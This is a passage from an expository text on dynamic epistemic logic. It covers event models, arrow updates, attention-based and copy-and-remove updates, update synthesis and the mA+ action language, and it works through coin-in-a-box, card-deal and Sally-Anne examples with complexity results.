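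The structure can also grow because updates create duplicate worlds. If the event model in which A may have looked and B cannot tell is applied to M₁ twice, the product has eight worlds. B's links connect all of them, so the pointed update keeps all eight. Only four differ in ways a belief formula can express, because the coin lies heads up or tails up and A either knows this or does not. For each side of the coin, the worlds in which A looked the first time, the second time or both times are duplicates. Bisimulation contraction merges them by replacing the structure with its smallest bisimilar equivalent, and some planning programs run it between updates.

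### Rewriting formulas, and the cost of evaluating them

Event models have reduction axioms too. Let [U, e]ψ mean that if e can occur, ψ is true afterwards. The axioms for negation and conjunction are those for deletion, with pre(e) in place of the announced formula. The other two are, in Herzig's formulation:

- [U, e]p ↔ (pre(e) → post(e, p));
- [U, e]B_a ψ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of B_a [U, f]ψ over all f with (e, f) ∈ Q_a).

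According to the second axiom, a believes ψ after e if, for every event f she would consider possible, she already believed that ψ would hold after f.

For the whisper, B's only link from m leads to n, so [U, m]B_B ψ is equivalent to *heads* → B_B [U, n]ψ. Since the n-worlds are an exact copy of the old structure, [U, n]ψ is equivalent to ψ, and the whole formula reduces to *heads* → B_B ψ. After the whisper, B therefore believes exactly what she believed before, however deeply ψ nests the agents' beliefs. For A, [U, m]B_A *heads* reduces to *heads* → B_A (*heads* → *heads*), which is always true.

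The axioms eliminate every event model, so private messages add nothing to what one can express about individual beliefs. This changes once the language can describe paths of any length, as it can with common belief. *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022) gives a sentence of this kind, about the result of a private announcement, that is not equivalent to any sentence or set of sentences using only public announcements.

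As with announcements, rewriting can make formulas exponentially longer. In *On the Complexity of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Aucher and Schwarzentruber (2013) worked out how computationally hard the underlying problems are.

| Problem | With public announcements | With event models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking: is this formula true in this state? | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Satisfiability: is it true in any state? | PSPACE-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |

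PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. All known methods for solving the complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. NEXPTIME is a larger class that contains the problems whose positive answers a computer can check in exponential time, given the right hint. The NEXPTIME result assumes that formulas can also describe a choice between two events.

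Aucher and Schwarzentruber's model-checking algorithm saves memory by never building the product. It stores one world of the original structure and the sequence of events so far. To evaluate a belief, it tries each combination of a linked world and linked events in turn, checking the preconditions and reusing the same memory each time. It may still have to try exponentially many combinations.

No fundamentally easier method exists for model checking unless one exists for every problem in PSPACE. The proof translates another PSPACE-complete problem into model checking. That problem is to decide whether a formula holds for both values of one variable, some value of the next, both values of the third and so on. Model checking remains PSPACE-complete even when restricted to two agents and S5 structures, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*.

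### Which properties of links survive

If a's links are transitive in both M and U, they are transitive in the product. Suppose she has links from (w, e) to (v, f) and from (v, f) to (u, g). Then (w, v) and (v, u) are in R_a, so (w, u) is too. Similarly, (e, g) is in Q_a, so she has a link from (w, e) to (u, g). The same argument works for the Euclidean condition, and reflexivity is preserved because loops at w and e give a loop at (w, e). All three conditions require links only between given worlds, and the product contains those links whenever it contains the worlds.

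The whisper turns an S5 structure into one that is not S5, because B has no loop at m in the event model. The links in U are serial, transitive and Euclidean, which suits an agent who can be mistaken about what is happening. Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi require every agent's links between events to form an equivalence relation. This requirement keeps the product in S5 but excludes the whisper, since every agent must then consider the actual event possible.

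Seriality, however, can be lost, because it requires that some linked world exist, and the product may have dropped it. For a whispered φ, serial links stay serial exactly when A, at every φ-world, has a link to some φ-world. Herzig notes that the same problem affects any condition that requires a world to exist. One such condition is confluence, which some philosophers prefer to the Euclidean condition for knowledge. It says that if an agent's links lead from one world to two others, links from both of those must lead to a common world. A public announcement that is false only at that common world destroys confluence.

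An example from Aucher and Schwarzentruber shows how easily seriality fails. The Duke of Wellington sends Marshal Blücher a message saying that he wants to attack at dawn. When Blücher receives it, Wellington believes that nothing has happened, and therefore that Blücher still does not know. Blücher then replies that he knows. Aucher and Schwarzentruber conclude that when Wellington receives this reply, he "knows" that Blücher knows.

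By the truth clause, Wellington knows that Blücher knows, but only because he has no links left. He considered only one world possible, where Blücher did not know, and the precondition of the reply is false there. He therefore also "knows" that Blücher does not know. The slip does not affect the paper's theorems. A better event model for the original message would leave Wellington unsure whether it had arrived, and he would then learn something from the reply.

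### Who writes the event model

Whoever writes an event model must specify link by link who observes what. Burigana and Fabiano consider this too low a level for describing planning problems. With three agents A, B and C, a message that only A and B hear needs a different event model from the same message when only A and C hear it. If each of k agents either hears or misses a message, it may need 2ᵏ event models.

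They therefore attach links to types of observer, such as full observer and oblivious agent, instead of to named agents. Each agent has a condition for each type, and exactly one of these conditions must hold in the current state. The product uses the links of the type whose condition holds for that agent. The modeller writes the message once, and the state determines who hears it. The action language mA+ also uses conditions on the state to determine who observes an action.

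In Burigana and Fabiano's definition, the state assigns each agent one type that applies in every world. Suppose A is near enough to hear the message, and B hears it too but is not sure that A is near enough. The update gives A the links of a full observer even in the worlds where A is too far away. B therefore comes to believe, without reason, that A heard it. Herzig describes a similar restriction in a family of compact models built from what each agent can observe. Early versions assumed that everyone's ability to observe was common knowledge, and later versions dropped this assumption.

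Schlögl and colleagues construct the event model from a formula that describes the desired result. Their algorithm starts with an actual event whose precondition is ⊤. For each belief operator in the formula, it adds an event whose precondition is what the agent concerned should believe about the fluents. It also gives that agent a link to the new event and a loop at it. Finally, it adds an event in which nothing happens. If an agent still has no link from some event, the algorithm adds one from that event to this last one.

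The method can produce changes that no truthful message could. In one example, three brothers, Balder, Loki and Thor, face an exam question whose answer is either p or ¬p. It is common belief that none of them knows which. Loki tricks Balder into believing that Thor is convinced of p and that Loki agrees, while Balder himself stays undecided. A private message to Balder that Thor believes p would leave Balder with no links, because Thor does not believe p in any world Balder considers possible. The constructed event model works without such a world because it changes Thor's links within the part of the graph that represents Balder's view of him. The real Thor's beliefs stay as they were. The original two worlds become eight with the pointed update and nine with the full product.

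The algorithm accepts only formulas that add beliefs. It cannot make an agent forget something or become unsure, and it cannot handle a goal such as "A or B believes p", which more than one change would satisfy. For the formulas it accepts, Schlögl and colleagues prove that the update always achieves its goal and does not change unrelated beliefs.

Herzig has two further complaints about event models. The first is that [U, e]ψ puts a graph inside a formula, although logicians normally keep a language separate from the structures that interpret it. He finds only one proposed remedy satisfactory, a language from 2014 that builds event models out of private announcements to groups. The second is that an event model represents what A hears and what B misses, but not who whispered or why, so Herzig describes these systems as logics of observation, not of communication. Schlögl and colleagues acknowledge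 that their proposal does not solve this second problem.

### Whether the agents must know the graph

Artemov (2016) raises a more basic objection in *Knowing the Model*. He argues that Kripke structures, even before any update, presuppose that the agents have common knowledge of the structure. By the truth clause, an agent knows φ if φ is true in every world her links reach. To draw that conclusion herself, she would have to know which worlds those are and what is true in them.

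In Artemov's example, Bob tosses a coin, and Ann knows that it will land heads or tails. Unknown to her, the stakes are so high that she should not play without insurance (call this fact Q). If the structure contains only a heads world and a tails world, with Q true in both, then Ann knows Q. To make her ignorant of Q, we have to add worlds where Q is false. But then she is weighing up whether Q is true and ought to buy insurance to be safe, whereas in the story the question has never occurred to her.

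Artemov starts instead from complete descriptions of possible situations, which include what each agent knows. He then derives the links from these descriptions, giving an agent a link from w to x if everything she knows at w is true at x. In such a model, Q can be true in every world that Ann's links reach without her knowing it. The model is a Kripke structure only if this never happens. For one agent and one fluent p, S5 allows four complete descriptions, since p can be true or false and the agent may or may not know which. Of the 15 non-empty sets of these descriptions, only seven are Kripke structures.

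Artemov still uses Kripke structures. He proves that each of his models is part of one, and he uses this fact to build them. For Ann, he takes the four-world structure in which she is unsure about Q, lists the formulas true in each world, and deletes the two worlds where Q is false. Ann still does not know Q, because he keeps the original lists for the remaining worlds. Updating on a public announcement of Q would delete the same two worlds but re-evaluate her beliefs in the remaining structure, so she would know Q.

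Schlögl and colleagues extend the objection to secrets, arguing that an update of a graph that everyone knows could leak information. The whisper leaks nothing to B, at least if a leak means a change in what she believes, because the reduction axiom shows that her beliefs are the same before and after, at every level of nesting. Artemov's argument is stronger as a point about awareness. The truth clause gives B a definite attitude to every formula within the worlds that her links reach, and no event model can represent a matter she has never thought of.

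Their algorithm solves this by automatically giving each agent a private part of the graph. For the goal that A believes *heads*, it creates three events, and the pointed update of M₁ has four worlds. One is the actual world, which no agent's links reach. Another represents A's view, and the coin lies heads up there too. The other two are a copy of M₁ for B. With an actual event whose precondition is ⊤, the same event model can also represent a lie. If the coin lay tails up, A would still come to believe *heads*, whereas the event m could not occur.

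When the message is true, however, the actual world and the world for A's view have the same fluents, and each agent's links from them lead to the same worlds. The two are therefore bisimilar, and merging them gives back the three worlds of the ordinary product. The private parts make the separate viewpoints easier to see in the graph, but they don't change the truth value of any belief formula.

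## Looking at one's own card: removing links under conditions

The whisper enlarged the structure because B missed it. When card players pick up their cards in front of one another, nobody misses anything, so the structure needs no extra worlds. But each player learns something different, depending on which card she holds. A public announcement cannot represent this, because it gives every agent the same information in every world. Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne introduced arrow update logic for such cases in 2011 ("arrow" is their word for a link). *The Undecidability of Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kuijer, 2016) explains it with a card game.

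### Nine triples for six deals

Agents A, B and C each have one of three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, face down in front of them. The six possible deals give six worlds. In world 213, for example, A holds card 2, B holds card 1 and C holds card 3. The fluent 1_A means that A holds card 1. Before anyone looks, each agent has links from every world to every world, including itself, which makes 36 links per agent and 108 in total.

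An arrow update U is a finite set of triples (φ, a, ψ), where φ is the source condition, a is an agent and ψ is the target condition. It leaves the worlds and fluents alone and keeps a link only if some triple matches it:

R′_a = {(u, v) ∈ R_a : for some (φ, a, ψ) in U, (M, u) ⊨ φ and (M, v) ⊨ ψ}.

The triple (1_A, A, 1_A) keeps A's links between deals in which she holds card 1. When all three agents pick up their cards, the update has nine such triples, one for each agent and card. At 123, A's links then lead only to 123 and 132. Her links divide the deals into three pairs with four links each, as do B's and C's. Each agent therefore has 12 links, and the total falls from 108 to 36.

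All six worlds are still needed. At 123, A considers 132 possible. At 132, B holds card 3 and considers 231 possible. At 231, A holds card 2 and considers 213 possible. Two more steps of this kind reach 312 and 321. Deleting any world would therefore change what some agent believes about the others.

If only A picks up her card, the update contains her three triples together with (⊤, B, ⊤) and (⊤, C, ⊤), which leaves 84 links. Omitting the last two triples would remove all of B's and C's links, because an arrow update keeps only the links that match at least one of its triples. Adding triples can therefore only make an update less informative. If B looks next and then C, the total falls to 60 and then to 36, the same result as when all three look at once.

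Several earlier updates are special cases. Link cutting with φ uses the triple (⊤, a, φ) for every agent a, and its variant uses (φ, a, φ) and (¬φ, a, ¬φ). When A looks into the box while B and C watch, the triples (*heads*, A, *heads*), (¬*heads*, A, ¬*heads*), (⊤, B, ⊤) and (⊤, C, ⊤) turn M₁ into M₂.

The reduction axioms for fluents, negation and conjunction are the same as for link cutting. The axiom for belief has one part for each of the agent's triples:

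[U]B_a χ ↔ the conjunction of φ → B_a (ψ → [U]χ) over all (φ, a, ψ) in U.

To find out where A believes 1_A after everyone has looked, we evaluate three formulas in the old structure: 1_A → B_A (1_A → 1_A), 2_A → B_A (2_A → 1_A) and 3_A → B_A (3_A → 1_A). At 123 the first is trivially true, and the other two are true because A holds neither card 2 nor card 3. At 213 the second is false because A considers 213 itself possible and holds card 2 there, not card 1.

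### Why an event model needs more

An event model can also represent the players picking up their cards, with one event for each deal. The precondition of each event is that its deal is the actual one, and an agent has links between events that give her the same card. The product update keeps only the six of the 36 world-event pairs in which the world and the event have the same deal.

The update needs at least six events. Suppose the successor paired one event e with both 123 and 213. At 123, A must still consider 123 possible, so she needs a link from e to some event f that can occur at 123. But in the old structure she also had a link from 213 to 123. The product would then contain a link from (213, e) to (123, f), and A would hold card 2 while considering it possible that she held card 1. Any two deals differ in at least two agents' cards, so the same argument shows that no two deals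 can share an event.

With n players and n cards, the arrow update has n² triples, while the event model needs at least n! events. For ten players, that is 100 triples compared with at least 3,628,800 events. The arrow update shortens only the description of the action, since the structure being updated still has a world for every deal.

Arrow updates cannot represent the whisper, because it requires a second heads world and an arrow update never adds worlds.

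### Adding copies

In a second paper of 2011, Kooi and Renne removed this limit with generalized arrow updates, which copy the worlds before cutting links. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues (2018), in *Arrow Update Synthesis*, call them arrow update models. Such an update has a finite set O of outcomes, one of them marked as actual. Each agent has a set of quadruples (o, φ, o′, ψ), which are triples with an outcome added at each end. The successor is as follows:

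- W′ = W × O;
- agent a has a link from (u, o) to (v, o′) if (u, v) ∈ R_a and she has some quadruple (o, φ, o′, ψ) with φ true at u and ψ true at v;
- each copy of a world has the same fluents as the original.

For the whisper, the outcomes are the earlier events m and n. A's quadruples are (m, ⊤, m, *heads*) and (n, ⊤, n, ⊤), and B's are (m, ⊤, n, ⊤) and (n, ⊤, n, ⊤). Applying them to M₁ gives four worlds, whereas the product gave three. The extra world is (t, m), but no link leads to it. The links among the other three worlds are the same as in the product.

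An arrow update can also need fewer outcomes than an event model needs events. Suppose A may have looked into the box and B cannot tell. The event model needed three events, because seeing heads and seeing tails have different preconditions. The arrow update needs only two outcomes, one for looking and one for not looking. A's quadruples from the looking outcome to itself keep her heads-to-heads and tails-to-tails links. B has links between both outcomes in every direction.

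Turning an event model into a generalized arrow update is easy. The events become outcomes, and the precondition of each event f becomes the target condition of every link to f, so no link leads to a pair that the product would have dropped. Turning an arrow update into an event model can require many more events. An outcome's links may depend on k different conditions, but links between events have no conditions, so each combination of truth values needs its own event. One outcome can therefore require 2ᵏ events.

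Kooi and Renne proved that generalized arrow updates and event models are equally expressive, both in the formulas they can state and in the updates they can perform, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. They differ slightly when an event's precondition is false, because the event model then yields no successor, while an arrow update always yields one. Some generalized arrow updates are exponentially smaller than any equivalent event model. Others can be larger, but only polynomially if the preconditions are ordinary belief formulas with no updates inside them.

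### Letting attention decide

Conditions on links also help with a problem in event models, where the modeller has to specify by hand who observes what. Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* studies this problem through the Sally-Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether children can attribute false beliefs to others. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the child has to say where Sally thinks the marble is.

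An ordinary event model gives the right answer, the basket, if Sally's only link from the moving event leads to an event in which nothing happens. But the story mentions only that Sally left, not that she missed the move. Bolander asks for faithfulness, which means that each action in the story should have a natural formal counterpart and the modeller should add nothing the story leaves out. He also asks for robustness, so the method should handle many such tasks, with beliefs nested to any depth. To meet both criteria, he attaches conditions to the links between events and uses fluents to record who can see whom. The action language mA+ also makes observation depend on conditions, and Buckingham et al. (2024) argue that their semantics for the related language mA* meets both criteria.

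Bolander's conditions apply only at the source of a link. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) adds conditions at the target. An edge-conditioned event model has the usual events and preconditions, but each agent's links between events are quadruples (e, φ, f, ψ). The product pairs worlds with events as before. Agent a has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) if (w, v) ∈ R_a and she has a quadruple (e, φ, f, ψ) with φ true at w and ψ true at v. The other formalisms are special cases of this one.

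| Formalism | Events or outcomes | Preconditions | Conditions on links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow update | one | ⊤ | any |
| Generalized arrow update | several | ⊤ | any |
| Event model | several | any | ⊤ |
| Edge-conditioned event model | several | any | any |

A screen in the room briefly shows that the coin lies heads up while agent A is watching the screen and agent B is reading. It is common belief that A is watching. Let att_a be the fluent that agent a is paying attention to the screen. There are four worlds: h1 and t1, where att_B is true, and h0 and t0, where it is false. The actual world is h0. Initially, A knows neither which side of the coin is up nor whether B is watching, so A has links between all four worlds. B knows whether she is watching but not which side is up, so her links join h1 with t1 and h0 with t0.

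The model has two events, m, in which the screen shows heads, with precondition *heads*, and n, in which nothing happens, with precondition ⊤. Each agent a has three conditional links:

- from m to m, if att_a is true at both ends;
- from m to n, if att_a is false at the source;
- from n to n, always.

Six pairs of a world and an event survive.

| World | A's links lead to | B's links lead to |
|---|---|---|
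| (h0, m), actual | (h0, m), (h1, m) | (h0, n), (t0, n) |
| (h1, m) | (h0, m), (h1, m) | (h1, m) |
| (h0, n), (t0, n) | all four n-worlds | (h0, n), (t0, n) |
| (h1, n), (t1, n) | all four n-worlds | (h1, n), (t1, n) |

At the actual world, A believes *heads*. She is unsure whether B believes it too, because B believes it in (h1, m) but not in (h0, m). B believes that nothing has happened, so she believes that A is still ignorant, even though she knows that A is watching the screen.

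Burigana and Fabiano's observer types are the same in every world, so they would make A believe that B had missed the screen. Edge conditions avoid this because the update checks them separately in each world.

#### How much smaller the models are

An earlier model of attention by Belardinelli and Bolander used ordinary events, which must specify who is attending to what. For n agents and k revealed facts, its definition gives (1 + 2ⁿ)ᵏ events, while the edge-conditioned version has 2ᵏ. With two agents and two facts, the earlier model has 25 events and the edge-conditioned version has 4. The number of events in the edge-conditioned version doesn't depend on the number of agents, but it doubles with every additional fact.

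Belardinelli and colleagues prove that edge-conditioned and ordinary event models can perform the same updates. Putting ⊤ on every link turns an ordinary model into an edge-conditioned one and enlarges it at most linearly. The reverse translation splits events, as described for outcomes, which can make the model unavoidably larger. With one revealed fact p and n agents, for example, the edge-conditioned model grows in proportion to n, but any equivalent ordinary model has at least 2ⁿ events.

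For each group G of agents, the proof builds a structure with two worlds. At the actual world, p is true and exactly the agents in G are attending. Every agent's only link from there leads to the other world, where p is false. After the update, exactly the agents outside G still have a link to a world where p is false. An ordinary event fixes each agent's links unconditionally, so each of the 2ⁿ groups needs a different actual event.

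In these structures, the attentive agents end up with no links, since they were all sure that p was false. The result does not depend on this, because the same count works if every agent is given a loop at both worlds, which makes the structures serial before and after the update. However, Belardinelli and colleagues note that the attention model would lose its exponential advantage if it had source conditions but no target conditions.

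#### What an inattentive agent believes about herself

In Belardinelli and colleagues' main example, Ann is reviewing a job applicant's CV, which shows several papers in leading journals and significant contributions to diversity. She pays attention to the papers but not to the diversity work, yet believes she attends to everything. An AI agent that has read the whole CV knows that Ann believes this, but it doesn't know what she actually attends to.

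After reading, Ann believes that the applicant has published the papers and has no belief either way about the diversity work. In the model, her beliefs change as if the CV had mentioned only the papers. She also still believes that she pays attention to everything, so she cannot tell from her own beliefs that she missed anything. The AI agent considers it possible that she learned any part of the CV.

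In the general version of the logic, an agent can attend to any formula, including one about other agents' beliefs. If C attends to B_A *heads* but not to B_B *heads*, she takes in A's announcement that the coin lies heads up and ignores the same announcement from B. The logic imposes no conditions on attention, so an agent may attend to φ ∧ ψ and not to ψ ∧ φ. Belardinelli and colleagues offer optional principles to exclude such cases. Under one of them, attending to a conjunction is equivalent to attending to both its parts. This suits agents who can divide their attention, but not those who can attend to each part only separately.

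Attention in this sense differs from awareness because it determines what an agent learns from an event without restricting what she already believes. The model therefore does not resolve Artemov's objection about questions that have never occurred to an agent. Ann's links still reach worlds with and without the diversity work, so the model represents her as undecided about it.

### Copying first, then removing

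Generalized arrow updates copy the structure and cut links in a single step. *Logics with Copy and Remove*, by Areces, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, separates the two. The copy operation makes one copy of the structure for each event and labels each copy with a new fluent. If two worlds were linked, every copy of the first is linked to every copy of the second. The remove operation then cuts an agent's links from worlds where φ is true to worlds where ψ is true, whereas an arrow update lists the links to keep.

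The product update for the whisper takes one copy and two rounds of removal. With only A and B, M₁ has eight links.

| Step | Worlds | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Copy M₁ for the events m and n | 4 | 32 |
| Remove links to (t, m), where the precondition of m is false | 4 | 24 |
| Remove links that the event model lacks | 4 | 14 |

The second round of removal cuts A's links between the two copies and all of B's links into the m-copy. No link now leads to (t, m), and without that world the structure has the three worlds and 11 links of the product. Formally, the two states are bisimilar if one ignores the labels. Areces and colleagues require the links in event models to be equivalence relations. Their own example of a private message does not meet this requirement, but the translation never uses it.

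The method requires preconditions to be Boolean, that is, built from fluents without belief operators. Removing links cannot change a fluent, so the order of the removals doesn't affect whether these preconditions hold. But removing links can change beliefs, so the order could matter if preconditions included them. Suppose one event's precondition is that A does not know which side is up. If an earlier removal cuts some of A's links, this condition may be false when a later removal tests it. Areces and colleagues leave preconditions with belief operators to future work.

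Copying and removing are event models, so the translation breaks a complicated event model into simple ones. Removing A's links from φ-worlds to ψ-worlds takes four events, one for each combination of truth values of φ and ψ. The other agents have all 16 possible links between these events, and A has all but the four that go from an event where φ is true to an event where ψ is true. With copying and removal of single links, deciding whether a formula is true in some state is NEXPTIME-complete, as it is for event models.

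### Whether some update achieves a goal

So far we have started from a given update and asked what follows from it. We can also start from a goal and ask whether any update achieves it. Van Ditmarsch notes that this is close to planning, since working out what to announce to make φ true amounts to finding a plan for φ. Logicians study the question by adding an operator ⟨some⟩ to the language, where ⟨some⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one update of a given kind.

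If the updates are plain arrow updates, no program can decide whether an arbitrary formula of this language is true in any state. *The Undecidability of Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic* proves this for languages with at least six agents and structures with no restrictions on their links. The proof uses the tiling problem, which is to decide whether copies of a given finite set of square tiles, each with coloured edges, can cover an infinite plane so that the colours of touching edges match. No program can decide this correctly for every set.

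The proof constructs a formula that is true in some state if and only if the given tiles can cover the plane. Each position on the plane is a world. Four agents have links up, down, left and right, the fifth has links from a starting world to all positions, and the sixth has a loop at every world. Ordinary belief formulas can express that neighbouring colours match, but not that going up and then right leads to the same place as going right and then up, which the worlds must satisfy to form a grid.

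The new operator can express that no arrow update keeps the sixth agent's loop at the end of one path and cuts it at the end of another. This is true if both paths end at the same world. It is false if they end at worlds that some formula distinguishes, because an update can use that formula as a condition. The statement is therefore close enough to saying that the paths end at the same world to force the worlds into a grid. Kuijer (2017) proves in *Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic with Common Knowledge is neither RE nor co-RE* that once common knowledge is added, no program can even list all the formulas true in some state, or all those true in every state.

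*Arrow Update Synthesis* shows that the question becomes decidable when ⟨some⟩ ranges over generalized arrow updates. This is consistent with the undecidability result, because the tiling proof no longer works when updates can copy worlds. Two paths that used to end at the same world can now end at different copies of it, and an update can keep the loop at one copy while removing it at the other. Allowing more updates therefore makes the problem easier, because the operator can no longer be used to test whether two paths meet.

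The proof of decidability depends on one law. Some update makes agent a consider each of φ₁, …, φₙ possible while believing ψ if and only if, for each φᵢ, she already considers possible a world where some update makes φᵢ ∧ ψ true. To construct the update, one finds a suitable update for each φᵢ, places them side by side, and adds a new outcome with links for a to all of them, on the condition that ψ will be true at the other end of the link. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues explain this update as telling the agent that one of several things is happening but not which. By applying the law repeatedly, one can rewrite any formula with ⟨some⟩ as an ordinary belief formula.

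Van Ditmarsch and colleagues use the same steps to construct, for every goal φ, a single generalized arrow update that achieves φ in every state where any such update can. Neither public announcements nor plain arrow updates can meet this requirement.

An example adapted from their paper shows why announcements fail. The fluents p, q and r are all true in worlds u and u′, only r is true in v, and only q is true in w. Besides the actual world, A considers v possible at u and w possible at u′, while B considers w possible at u and v possible at u′. The goal is that A believes p and B does not. Announcing q achieves this at u by deleting v, and announcing r achieves it at u′ by deleting w. No single announcement works at both worlds, because it would have to delete v and keep w for u, and do the opposite for u′. The arrow update with triples (⊤, A, p) and (⊤, B, ⊤) does work at both, although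 plain arrow updates cannot achieve some other goals.

Hales had already proved a similar synthesis result for event models, but his construction may need several possible actual events, and which one is used depends on the world. A generalized arrow update needs only one actual outcome, because its source conditions can encode this dependence. If the goal is a disjunction, for example, the outcome uses the links from the update for the first disjunct at worlds where that update would succeed, and the links from the update for the second disjunct at all other worlds.

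The synthesised update may change much more than intended. If the goal is only that A believes *heads*, the construction gives A no links from the actual world, since an agent without links believes everything. B, whom the goal does not mention, also loses her links there. Adding to the goal that A considers *heads* possible gives A a link, but B still has none. Schlögl and colleagues object that existing synthesis methods typically do not try to minimise changes, so their own construction gives agents links even where the goal does not require any.

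The law also limits every update in this family. In M₃ the coin lies heads up, but C's only link from h leads to t. No generalized arrow update can make C consider *heads* possible, because she does not already consider any world possible where *heads* is true. Copying worlds does not help, because every link between copies comes from a link in the old structure.

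## Peeking into a box: removal by executability and observation

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) notes that specifying links by hand is far from trivial. The action language mA+ avoids this by letting the modeller describe an action in short, English-like statements. The current state then determines which worlds and links the update removes.

*An Action Language for Reasoning about Beliefs in Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2012) defined these updates with event models. In 2015, Baral and colleagues defined them again as operations on the Kripke structure itself.

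### The statements

In the full version of the coin story, the box is locked and only A has a key. A wants to find out which side of the coin is up and wants B to know that she has found out, but C should not notice anything. Six kinds of statement describe what the agents can do and who observes it.

| Statement | Example | Meaning of the example |
|---|---|---|
| executable a if ψ | executable open(A) if has_key(A) ∧ B_A has_key(A) | A can open the box only if she has the key and believes that she has it |
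| a causes ℓ if ψ | open(A) causes opened | Afterwards the box is open |
| a determines f | peek(A) determines *heads* | Peeking shows whether the coin lies heads up |
| a announces φ | shout_tail(A) announces ¬*heads* | A tells her listeners that the coin lies tails up |
| X observes a if φ | B observes open(A) if looking(B) | B sees A open the box if she is looking at it |
| X aware of a if φ | B aware of peek(A) if looking(B) | B sees A peek if she is looking, but not what A sees |

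Here ℓ is a fluent or its negation. An action can change the world, sense a fluent or make an announcement, but it does only one of these. The conditions for executing an action and for its effects may mention beliefs, while the conditions for observing it may mention only fluents.

An agent's role in an action depends on which observation conditions are true at the actual world before the update. She is a full observer if one of her "observes" conditions is true there, a partial observer if one of her "aware of" conditions is, and oblivious if none of either kind is. The conditions must never make her both a full and a partial observer. World-changing actions have no partial observers.

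The same action can therefore have different observers at different times. Suppose A lifts a block while B is watching, puts it down, distracts B and lifts it again. In mA+ the two lifts are the same action, while an ordinary event model would need different links for each. Baral and colleagues add that a planner can try out a finite list of named actions, whereas there are infinitely many event models. They also object that nobody can perform an event model, since its links represent what the bystanders notice. A can perform peek(A) because whether B is looking is part of the state, not the action.

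### Copying, removing and joining

Updates in the 2015 version use four graph operators:

- **World subtraction** removes a set of worlds together with every link into or out of them.
- **Link subtraction** removes a set of links and leaves the worlds alone.
- **A replica** is a copy of the structure with new names for the worlds. The copy of u is written u′ here.
- **Joining** puts the replica beside the original and keeps the links of both. It also gives each oblivious agent a link from u′ to v whenever she had a link from u to v in the original.

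The printed definition of joining requires both structures to have the same number of worlds, but they no longer do once an update has removed a world from the replica. The construction still works because each remaining copy corresponds to a different original world.

Let ψ be the executability condition of a sensing action and f the fluent it determines. If ψ is false at the actual world s, the action cannot take place and there is no successor. Otherwise the update proceeds as follows.

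1. Make a replica of the structure.
2. Remove from the replica every world u′ for which ψ was false at u.
3. Remove all the oblivious agents' links from the replica.
4. Remove the full observers' links between worlds of the replica that differ on f.
5. Join the replica to the original, so that the oblivious agents' links lead back to the original worlds.

The new actual world is s′. Step 2 is included because everyone who sees the action can conclude that it was possible. Step 4 uses the variant of link cutting that settles a question publicly, but applies it only to the full observers. Partial observers keep all their links between the worlds that remain in the replica.

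Now suppose that A peeks into the box while B watches and C is distracted, and that it is common belief that the box is open, that A and B are looking at it, and that C is not. In the starting structure, M₁, the coin lies heads up and nobody knows it.

| Step | Change | Worlds | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | M₁ | 2 | 12 |
| 1 | Add h′ and t′ with copies of all 12 links | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | Remove nothing, since A can peek in both worlds | 4 | 24 |
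| 3 | Remove C's four links between h′ and t′, including loops | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | Remove A's links (h′, t′) and (t′, h′) | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | Add C's links from h′ and t′ to h and t | 4 | 22 |

The successor has these links:

| World | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| h′, actual | h′ | h′, t′ | h, t |
| t′ | t′ | h′, t′ | h, t |
| h | h, t | h, t | h, t |
| t | h, t | h, t | h, t |

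At h′, A believes *heads*. B doesn't know which side is up but believes that A knows, since A's only link at each of h′ and t′ is a loop. C's links lead into the unchanged original structure, so she still believes that nobody knows. A and B both know that C believes this.

As after the whisper, the successor is not an S5 structure, since C has no loop at h′.

If C had been watching too, no links would lead from the replica to the original, and the replica would be M₂. If neither B nor C had been watching, B's links would also lead back to the original. Nothing would then lead to t′, so it would be removed, leaving the three worlds needed to represent A's secret look.

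#### What observers learn from executability

In this example, step 2 removed nothing because everyone already knew that the box was open. Suppose instead that only A knows whether it is open, and that this is common belief. There are now four worlds, since the box may be open or closed and the coin may show heads or tails. In the actual world, the box is open. A peeks, with B watching and C distracted as before.

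A cannot peek into a closed box, so step 2 removes the two closed-box worlds from the replica, leaving six worlds in the successor. B's links lead only to the two remaining copies. She has learned that the box is open and that A knows which side of the coin is up. C's links still lead to all four original worlds, so she remains unsure whether the box is open.

Executability conditions that mention beliefs work the same way. A can shout "tails" only if she believes it, so the other observers learn that she believed it.

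### The same update as an event model

The 2012 version uses a single template with three events for all sensing actions. In σ the action shows that f is true, in τ it shows that f is false, and in ε nothing happens.

| | σ | τ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | ψ ∧ f | ψ ∧ ¬f | ⊤ |
| Full observers' links lead to | σ | τ | ε |
| Partial observers' links lead to | σ, τ | σ, τ | ε |
| Oblivious agents' links lead to | ε | ε | ε |

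The actual event is σ or τ, depending on whether f is true. For peek(A) in M₁, the product update forms six pairs and drops (t, σ) and (h, τ), whose preconditions fail. Four worlds remain: (h, σ), (t, τ), (h, ε) and (t, ε). Renaming them h′, t′, h and t gives the table above, with all 22 links.

The results match because the events and their links reproduce the effects of the steps. Every world where ψ is true satisfies the precondition of exactly one of σ and τ, so these two events together produce the replica after step 2. The missing link between σ and τ has the same effect on full observers as step 4, and the oblivious agents' links to ε have the same effect as steps 3 and 5. In 2015 Baral and colleagues proved that the two methods give equivalent states for all three types of action.

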